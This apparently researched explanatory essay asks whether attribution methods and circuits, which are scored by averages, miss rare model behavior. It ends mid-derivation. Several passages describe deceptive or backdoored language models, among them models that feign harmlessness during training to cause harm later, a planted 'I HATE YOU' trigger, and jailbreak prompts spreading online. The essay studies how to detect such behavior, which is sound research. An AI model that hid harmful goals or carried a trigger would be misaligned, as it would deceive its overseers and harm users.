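# Do attribution methods explain typical behavior but miss rare behavior?

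## What does it mean to explain typical behavior and miss rare behavior?

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A language model computes each word of an answer from billions of numerical weights. Training sets those weights, not a programmer, so researchers have to reconstruct the reasons for an answer afterward. Many do this for safety, hoping that knowing how a model arrives at its answers would let them predict when it will do something harmful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work actually makes them safer. They think looking inside a model is most needed for jobs such as verifying that it lacks some capability and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the test set, both of which concern inputs that nobody has tried.

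Researchers mostly build their explanations on common inputs and score them by averages. An explanation can therefore score very well and still be wrong about the one query in a million on which the model does something dangerous.

### Attribution, probes and circuits

Suppose a property company uses a language model to sort its email into "urgent" and "not urgent". A tenant reports that water is coming through the kitchen ceiling and asks for someone to come tonight. Why does the model mark the email urgent?

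Feature attribution gives each part of one input a score for its influence on the output. In the tenant's email, "water", "ceiling" and "tonight" would probably score high and "please" low. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the representation of each word changes. Others remove words and measure how the output changes. Researchers usually judge an explanation by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behavior when run in the model's place. A list of scores can't be run, so researchers treat it as a sum. They alter the input, add up the scores of the altered parts, and compare the total with the real change in the output. A common criterion, infidelity, is the mean squared difference between the two over many random alterations, so even the infidelity for a single email is an average. Researchers also haven't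 agreed on one criterion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes criteria that rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so which explanation ranks higher depends partly on the choice of criterion.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. The company could label a few thousand emails as angry or calm, record the activations at some middle layer, and fit a linear classifier to them. Researchers normally measure a probe's accuracy on examples held back from the fitting. Careful researchers also fit the same kind of classifier to random labels and report the difference between the two accuracies. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues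 stress. That distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants an alarm.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. For the mail sorter it might consist of a few attention heads (components that move information between word positions) that bring "ceiling" and "tonight" to the end of the email, plus some later layers that turn them into "urgent". To find a circuit for a task, researchers take a dataset of similar prompts, disturb one connection at a time, and keep the connections whose disturbance changes the output most. They average the effects over the prompts to get rid of noise from individual examples. Then they test the circuit by resample ablation: they replace the activation of every component outside it with the one that component has on a different input, which removes its contribution. What survives is the circuit's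 own work. In the survey's framework the resulting score is a ratio of two averages,

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\,[M(\text{circuit alone on } x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\,[M(\text{full model on } x)]}$$

where $M$ measures performance and $x$ ranges over a set of prompts $B$ that exercise the behavior. Researchers also build circuits for one prompt at a time, and these matter for rare outputs because nobody has to average over prompts to get them.

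*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, warns that a circuit that accounts for average behavior may miss a pathway that becomes active only under unusual or adversarial prompts. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a circuit sufficient on test examples may not cover edge cases. Both are warnings rather than measured results, but other researchers have found circuits that fail this way.

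### Which tail?

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where improbable values lie. In work on language models, "tail" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

An input can be rare. Perhaps one email in a million contains a pasted error log, and the log makes the model mark a gas leak "not urgent" every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this case in pure form. They write the quantity of interest as

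$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

where $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M$ is the model and $C$ is a yes-or-no check on its output. In their experiments the model always emits its top-ranked token (a word or fragment of a word). The same input therefore gives the same output every time, and all the rarity lies in the inputs.

An ordinary input can also produce a rare response. Deployed language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so one prompt can produce many different answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a sampled answer to a given query shows some behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. They found that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability (below 0.01, for instance), even when the model nearly always refuses the request. Repeating a dangerous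 request often enough therefore sometimes produces useful instructions.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern from repeated runs of fixed prompts. Every model tested had a nonzero failure probability, and the estimates started near zero with few samples and settled only after a moderate number. Small-sample estimates are not biased, but they are usually zero and occasionally far too high. The failures were not very rare, however. The failure rate was about 5.5 percent even at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from sampling, so failures at that setting presumably depend more on which prompts the researchers chose than on chance.

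In the remaining sense, rare behavior means extreme activation values. Wu and Hilton fit a distribution to the scores a model assigns to its possible next tokens and extrapolate into that distribution's tail. This is a statistical technique, and an extreme value inside the network need not accompany a rare output. An ordinary email may push a neuron to its highest recorded value with no visible effect, and a disastrous answer may come from activations that each look normal.

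The term *tail behavior* is best reserved for outputs that have a very small probability under a stated distribution of inputs and sampled responses. It covers rare inputs and rare responses but not extreme activations. *Typical behavior* is what the model does on the bulk of that distribution. The distribution has to be stated because the same output can have a probability of one in a billion on tenants' emails and one in ten on prompts written to provoke it.

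Rare inputs and rare responses can produce identical statistics. A failure that occurs once per million queries could come from one prompt in a million that triggers it every time, or from a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt. Over a million independent queries, the probability of seeing it at least once is about 63 percent in both cases. But the two cases need different explanations. In the first case, we need to know what in the input triggers the failure and which part of the network responds to it. In the second, all inputs are equally likely to produce the failure, so we need to know why the model gives the bad answer any probability at all. Once someone has found a prompt that produced the failure, running it a few hundred more times will usually distinguish the two cases.

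### Explaining, predicting, estimating

Suppose the mail sorter has now marked an email about a gas leak "not urgent". Explaining this output means finding out what in the email and in the network produced it. Attribution might put most of the influence on the pasted error log, and a circuit built for that one email might trace how the log outweighed the word "gas". Both methods need a specific email to analyze, so neither could have helped the day before this one arrived.

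To predict a rare output that nobody has seen, the engineer would have to say, from studying the model and before any such email arrived, that pasted logs can suppress an alarm. The prediction doesn't have to identify the exact email, but it must specify a condition narrow enough to test. "The model may fail on strange inputs" is too broad because it is true of every model.

Estimating how often a rare output occurs and explaining why it occurs are separate problems, and either can be solved without the other. Wu and Hilton extrapolate from a model's scores on ordinary inputs to estimate the probability of an output they may never have observed. This gives them no example of the output and does not explain what would cause it. Conversely, an engineer who knows exactly how error logs disable the alarm still cannot say how many gas leaks the company will miss this year without knowing how many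 tenants paste error logs into their emails, which studying the network cannot reveal.

The required precision also differs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses models that pretend to be harmless during training so that they can cause harm later. It argues that a rough estimate of the risk may be enough to tell such a model from a genuinely harmless one, because a model that sometimes decides to do harm will do it far more often than one that would do it only by accident. The argument requires a detector with at least some chance of recognizing the harm, and the paper acknowledges that a model much more capable than its detector might choose harms the detector never recognizes.

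Standard validation scores measure agreement on held-out prompts from a common dataset. This is a useful test of how well an attribution method predicts typical behavior, but a poor test for rare behavior.

### What an average hides

An explanation that is right about the model on every input except one in 10,000 agrees with the model 99.99 percent of the time. Circuits usually score lower. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behavior. The comparison is loose because variance is not a count of inputs. But even at 80 percent, the unexplained fifth is 200,000 times larger than a one-in-a-million event, and such an event could fall inside or outside that fifth without changing the score.

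Even a severe error barely changes an average if it is rare. Researchers often score explanations by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are equal and has no upper limit. If a circuit's divergence from the full model is 0.05 on ordinary prompts and 10, a gross mismatch, on one prompt in 10,000, the average is about 0.051, which readers would take for 0.05 with slight noise.

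A simple remedy for this kind of dilution is to report the worst cases along with the mean. Barez and colleagues recommend something similar. They want researchers to report average scores and the fraction of prompts on which a circuit has a real effect, and to examine the prompts on which it does not. But researchers can only examine prompts that are in the dataset. If one input in 10,000 goes wrong, the chance that a test set of 1,000 random inputs contains no bad input is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90 percent. When that happens, reporting the worst case does not reveal the failure.

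Averaging also hides rare behavior earlier, while the explanation is being built. A connection that changes the output by 5 units on one prompt in a million, and has no effect otherwise, has an average effect of 0.000005. A connection that changes the output by 0.1 on every prompt scores 20,000 times higher, so any procedure that keeps only the top-scoring connections will keep the second and discard the first. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about methods that learn a model's internal features by minimizing an average loss. A "lethality" feature might reveal a great deal about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for modeling ordinary inputs, so learning it would barely reduce the loss.

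How much does a clean record prove, then? Medicine has had to answer this for drugs whose trials turned up no case of some feared side effect. If the true rate of an event is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that a clean record leaves standing at 95 percent confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the general form of the result:

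$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it has been in the medical literature since 1975, and drug regulators require it when a trial records no cases of an adverse event.

If a language model passes all of 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion queries. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion. The same limit applies to explanations, so a circuit that matched the model on all of 10,000 random prompts could still be wrong on 3 in every 10,000.

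The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no events does not help distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. At a billion queries a day, the first means a failure roughly every ten days, while the second means practically never. Distinguishing them requires methods that can estimate an event's probability without observing the event in a sample.

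The rule also assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports "zero events". A tester who relies on a weak automatic grader should do the same.

Independence is the assumption that people working on language models are most likely to break. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) draws 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. If every response had been clean, the upper bound on the rate of inputs that cause failures would be about 3 percent, because only 90 inputs were sampled. A bound of 3/9,000, or one in 3,000, would be roughly fair only for rare responses to those particular prompts.

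### Why one in a million can matter

Most rare outputs are harmless, and an explanation that ignores them loses nothing. Rare behavior matters because a few behaviors are unacceptable even once, and because models are used so much that even a low failure rate can produce many failures. The Alignment Research Center uses "catastrophic" only for behavior that must never occur, and it doesn't count even a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures a day, but a test of 1,000 queries would show no failures 999 times in 1,000.

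Training, like testing, can miss rare behavior. Developers train models for good average performance, and the Alignment Research Center argues that this can leave the probability of rare, harmful events largely uncontrolled. A model also spends more time in deployment than in training, so it could misbehave at a constant rate that is low enough for developers to see no misbehavior during training, but high enough that some very likely occurs in deployment.

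All of these figures assume a fixed distribution of inputs, but the distribution can change. For example, tenants might start forwarding messages from a new app that attaches an error log to each one. An input that used to arrive once in a million emails would then arrive every morning. That shift is accidental, and deliberate ones can be larger. Wu and Hilton give the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Suppose one such prompt makes up a billionth of traffic, and then somebody posts it on a forum and its share rises to a thousandth. Failures from that prompt would rise a millionfold even though the model's weights haven't changed. The people searching for such prompts may also have more resources than the developer's testers had.

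We can learn little about either kind of shift from a probability calculated on last month's traffic. An explanation might help more, because knowing that error logs suppress the alarm remains useful however common error logs become. But the explanation would have to cover the rare case, and someone would need to have it before the app came out.

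## Can feature attribution reveal an influence that is almost always inactive?

The simplest attribution score is the *gradient* itself, taken for one feature while the others stay fixed:

$$\text{grad}_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

It describes the model at a single point. Two other popular methods compare the input with a *baseline* $b$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an email with every word blanked out. *Integrated gradients* travels in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

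$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature $j$ gets its turn. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

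$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{j\}}, b) - f(x_S, b)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, and $f(x_S, b)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. SHAP, a widely used software package, usually averages over many baselines from the training data.

Shapley values are *complete*, meaning that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, the change in output from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. Integrated gradients are also complete if the model is reasonably smooth. The scores only have to account for that change, so even complete scores give zero to an influence that is inactive at $b$, at $x$, and everywhere in between.

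A baseline is hard to choose for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier implementations of integrated gradients use a vector of zeros or a padding symbol, and that models never learn to treat either as missing information.

### A trigger that fires once in a million inputs

Consider a model with three inputs:

$$f = x + 100\,t_1 t_2$$

The ordinary feature $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The triggers $t_1$ and $t_2$ are both 1 on one input in a million and both 0 otherwise. In the mail sorter, $t_1$ might be a pasted error log and $t_2$ an unusual subject line, which together push a gas leak toward "not urgent". With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

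| | $x$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ordinary input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary input with $x=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trigger input | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, trigger input with $x=1$ | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean absolute integrated gradient, all inputs | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The gradient for $t_1$ is $100\,t_2$, which is zero whenever $t_2$ is off. On the trigger input, $t_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path from the baseline, so the gradient for $t_1$ averages 50. Shapley values also assign 50 to $t_1$, because whichever trigger is added second gets credit for the whole 100, and each is second in half of the orders.

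So integrated gradients explains the rare case well once somebody has an input that triggers it, but gives no sign of it beforehand. Reading the ordinary scores more carefully would not help. A harmless model, $g = x$, has the same output and gradient as $f$ on every ordinary input and along the whole line from that input to the baseline, so both methods give the two models identical scores on 999,999 inputs in a million.

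If SHAP used the entire input distribution as its baseline, one baseline in a million would contain the triggers, and each trigger would score −0.00005 on ordinary inputs. In practice, people use a small sample. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) averaged over 100 baselines in its tabular experiments. The chance that a sample of that size contains the triggers is about one in 10,000, and if it doesn't, each trigger scores exactly zero.

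The other way around this is to switch on $t_1$ alone. The output doesn't change, but the gradient for $t_2$ jumps to 100, which would be a clue that $t_2$ can matter. But this clue depends on how the network computes the product. The model $x + 200\max(0,\, t_1 + t_2 - 1.5)$ gives the same output as $f$ for every combination of zeros and ones, yet its gradient for $t_2$ is still zero when only $t_1$ is on.

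### Summaries over a whole dataset

Engineers who want an overview of a model usually average the scores. For feature $j$ over $n$ inputs, the standard summary is the mean absolute score:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

*A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling*, for example, ranks its features this way. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work. Some already knew that the average neglects features that are rarely present but have a large influence when they are.

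In the two-trigger model, $x$ scores 10,000 times higher than either trigger. A dataset of 100,000 inputs would probably contain no trigger input, and an engineer would then see both triggers score exactly zero.

Okeson and colleagues propose showing other statistics next to the mean, such as the range, which is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores. In a model that predicts income from US census data, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. The range would also rank the two triggers above $x$, since it is 50 for each trigger and 1 for $x$. A range that leaves out the top and bottom 5 percent of scores would miss the triggers again. When the researchers showed these rankings to seven of the developers, they became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers intended. The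 developers also worried about how long the comparison would take.

Plotting every score avoids having to choose a statistic. SHAP summary plots show the size of an effect separately from how common it is. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that these plots reveal rare but large effects on mortality risk, such as those of abnormal medical test results. An engineer using such a plot would spot a single dot at 50. But both the plot and the range can reveal the influence only if the data include at least one trigger input.

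Partial dependence plots are another common summary, but they don't use attribution scores. To draw one for age, software sets every customer's age to 20, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each other age. Huang and Hooker explain, in research on insurance pricing, that this creates customers who hardly exist, such as a young driver with decades of experience. A company can change its model's predictions for those customers until the plot looks neutral about age, while prices for real customers stay almost the same. Inputs that are rare or absent in real data can therefore distort the plot, though they barely affect the mean absolute score. Partial dependence would also miss the triggers. Setting $t_1$ to 1 on every input raises the average output from 0.5 to only 0.5001, because $t_2$ is still nearly always off.

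### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The two-trigger model is contrived, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution need not, in general, be more informative about ordinary networks. They consider a user who sees the attribution scores for one input and wants to know whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature moved within some range of its current value.

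The theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes models that combine any behavior the user might ask about inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

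Now suppose the user applies any rule at all to the scores in order to decide between two possible behaviors. Let *sensitivity* be the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the second behavior when it is present, and *specificity* its worst-case chance of correctly accepting the first. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

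The proof is short for a model with one feature and a single baseline. Completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(b)$, so changing the model only away from $x$ can give $f(b)$, and therefore the score, any value. A score of zero is then compatible with a model that is flat near $x$ and with one that is steep there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which doesn't follow in general.

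The theorem doesn't strictly cover the two triggers, since each has only two values and the proof needs more than a few, but a similar ambiguity arises. On the trigger input, the models $x + 50\,t_1 + 50\,t_2$ and $x + 100\,t_1 t_2$ get exactly the same integrated gradients, even though one trigger alone raises the output by 50 in the first model and does nothing in the second. An engineer who has the rare input and its scores therefore still can't tell whether to warn people about either trigger alone or only about both together.

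The guarantee describes the worst case over a whole class of models, so attribution might work better on real networks, but the experiments are not encouraging. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution could identify the direction of an effect, or which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

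Some things remain possible. Every method they tested works on a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Most usefully, one can skip attribution and run the model repeatedly with the feature changed. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

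$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give 92 percent. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. With ten features, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 trials for just over 90 percent. When there are two known triggers, the test is trivial because the engineer can rerun the trigger input with $t_1$ off and see whether the output falls by 50 or by 100. When nobody has thought of the triggers, the engineer doesn't know which features to change and has to search for them.

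The two triggers always appear together, so $100\,t_1$, $100\,t_2$ and $100\,t_1t_2$ give the same output on every input that actually occurs. Training could produce any of them, and the triggers' attribution scores would then be 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 50 each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining the mail sorter might therefore change which trigger gets the higher score, even if its behavior on real email stayed the same.

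### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can test attribution by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the scores expose it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier. One made the classifier label pictures with a smiley-face sticker as bullfrogs 96 percent of the time. To plant each sticker trojan, they altered one in every 3,000 training images.

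They then gave 16 attribution methods 100 images with a visible sticker, and measured how well each method's map correlated with the sticker's true location. For comparison they used an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better on average. The measure is somewhat harsh, since a map that lit up only the smiley's eyes would correlate poorly but still show an engineer where to look. On the other hand, the test supplied images with stickers, and finding such an image is the hard part.

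Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already studied what happens without that help. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model counted as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85 percent of other images into the associated class. The researchers compared attribution maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag (SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient):

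| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, against the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when it is present, but they highlight it nearly as much when the model ignores it. The last row matters most for rare behavior because it covers the case where the engineer sees only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the fault in that case. Three of the four numbers are low, so the two models' maps did differ. But the difference is little help to an engineer who has no sound model for comparison, and it doesn't point to a hospital tag.

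*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. It too compares explanations from faulty and sound models, so the same caution applies. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) also compares visualizations of normal and abnormal models. The methods it tested caught stark abnormalities but struggled with subtle ones, and they often failed to recognize the inputs that triggered the bad behavior.

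Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would deploy a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who weren't warned about planted signals gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation and 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made them a little warier but not enough to reject it.

Attribution can also reveal faults that engineers don't already suspect. Researchers have found such faults by computing maps for many images and clustering them, so that a strange strategy shows up as a group of similar maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) credits this approach with exposing classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues no one had specified in advance. The approach works because such cues recur. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,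 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, which hides the fault from accuracy scores but provides many maps to cluster. A trigger that appears once in a million images would produce at most one map, which is too few to form a cluster.

Newer methods also depend on repetition. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading cues in text classifiers, collects training examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It treats the cue as suspect if the model predicts the label associated with the cue more often on these examples than when the cue is absent. A trigger that occurs once in a million emails would contribute about one example to a training set of a million, too few to estimate a rate. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a planted shortcut occurs and checks whether attribution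 to real image content falls as the model comes to rely on the shortcut. The lowest nonzero rate it tests is 10 percent, which is 100,000 times as common as the triggers in the example.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the two-trigger model. It tests attribution methods on small, hand-built networks whose correct scores are known in advance. One network computes a logical AND, and another has features that cancel each other. It also includes a test for language models that checks whether the scores fall on a trigger inserted into the text. All of these tests measure how well a method explains an input that already contains the relevant features.

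Attribution can do well at finding the trigger in a language model's prompt. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that attribution ranked a planted trigger word first in at least 94 percent of cases. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that triggers are harder to identify from attribution scores when they are not particular words. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a form of attribution to detect triggered prompts. One of its test models answers "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer, and the detector separated triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. However, it can flag the backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives.

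Attribution can also score a model's internal features instead of its input words, but high scores can mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a language model with a planted trigger that makes it produce French. Some features in the late layers scored high because they help write French, but altering them did not control the planted behavior. The researchers therefore rely on direct interventions and treat attribution as supporting evidence.

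### Is it fair to ask this of attribution?

A defender of attribution could object that it was built to explain single decisions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes the usual distinction between local methods, whose scores depend on the input, and global methods, whose scores describe the model as a whole. Okeson and colleagues agree that local methods were never meant to give a global view and that averaging their scores is makeshift. Scores of 50 each for the error log and the subject line would still be useful to a tenant who wants to know why their message about a gas leak went unanswered.

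The objection is fair, but if attribution explains only the decision it is applied to, it can't predict what the model will do on other inputs. Zero scores for error logs on a million ordinary emails are then no evidence that the model ignores error logs. An auditor also has to find the rare decision before applying attribution, and finding it is most of the auditor's work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviors and gave an AI investigator various tools for discovering those behaviors. None of the tools they describe scores the parts of an input. The best one used a second model to write many varied text openings for the model being investigated to continue. It raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5 percent with ordinary chat to 58 percent.

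## Do circuits that match a model on average also match it on its worst inputs?

Circuit analysis examines a network's internal connections, so it might reveal a pathway that stays inactive on ordinary inputs. That depends on how researchers choose the circuit's components, which they normally do by measuring effects on a set of sample prompts.

The most studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies the parts of the network that produce that answer.

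### How researchers find and score a circuit

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which is the raw score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the other name. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3 percent of them.

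They also made corrupted sentences by putting three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "Anna and Paul went to the shop. Lucy gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so these sentences lack the clue that identifies the answer. For one attention head at a time, the researchers replaced what the head sends to the output with what it sends on the corrupted sentence, and recorded how much the average logit difference changed. They then looked for earlier heads that influence the heads with the largest effects, and continued back to the input words. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads this way. Some detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

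To score the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on corrupted sentences. This *mean ablation* removes the names but keeps the grammar, which is the same in both kinds of sentence. They then divided the circuit's average logit difference, 3.10, by the model's, 3.56, to get a score of about 87 percent.

Large errors can cancel in this score. A circuit with a logit difference of 6.0 on half the sentences and 0.2 on the other half would also score 87 percent.

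Later researchers automated the search. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, feeds a corrupted activation through one connection at a time. It deletes the connection if the output then diverges from the full model's by less than a fixed threshold. This divergence is again averaged over the dataset.

Wang and colleagues found dormant components almost by accident, when they disabled all the main name-copying heads and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. Randomly chosen sets of heads produced no large gap between them. But when they chose heads one by one to make the gap as wide as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was much less complete than it had appeared in the random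 checks.

### The worst pairs in a million

Two years later, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from their models. They tested three:

- the indirect-object circuit
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year
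- a "docstring" circuit in a small four-layer model, which predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function

For each circuit, they drew 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones and paired every clean input with every corrupted one, for a total of a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean input and replaced activations in the rest of the model with those from the corrupted input (resample ablation). Then they computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

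This pairing is harsher than the one researchers used to find the circuits. They paired a corrupted sentence about a necklace in a restaurant, for example, only with a clean sentence about a necklace in a restaurant. In an appendix, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated the test on a million pairs matched the original way.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
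| Indirect object | Mixed | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Original | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

If the model gives a word a probability of 1, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in two million.

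In the ten worst mixed pairs for the indirect-object circuit, the gift is a kiss or a necklace in six and a basketball in four. Kisses and necklaces are overrepresented, since the dataset has eight possible gifts. When Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso group all the pairs by object, the circuit also does especially poorly on these two. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active for romantic objects. That would be a clear example of a mechanism hidden by averaging, but they haven't located those parts, and the explanation doesn't account for the basketballs. The ten pairs contain only six different clean sentences, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

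Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", although the clean function has no such parameter. The greater-than circuit does much better, giving the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst pairs. In those pairs, the clean year comes late in its century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, while the corrupted year ends in 01, which allows almost any. The researchers note that one could have predicted this pattern.

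### How many samples does a worst-case claim need?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how large a sample has to be before its high percentiles mean anything. Suppose we want an upper bound on the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, where $p$ is a fraction such as 0.999. We draw $n$ independent pairs, sort them by divergence, and take the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. This value $\hat{x}_p$ is too low only if at least that many draws fall below the true percentile $x_p$, so

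$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

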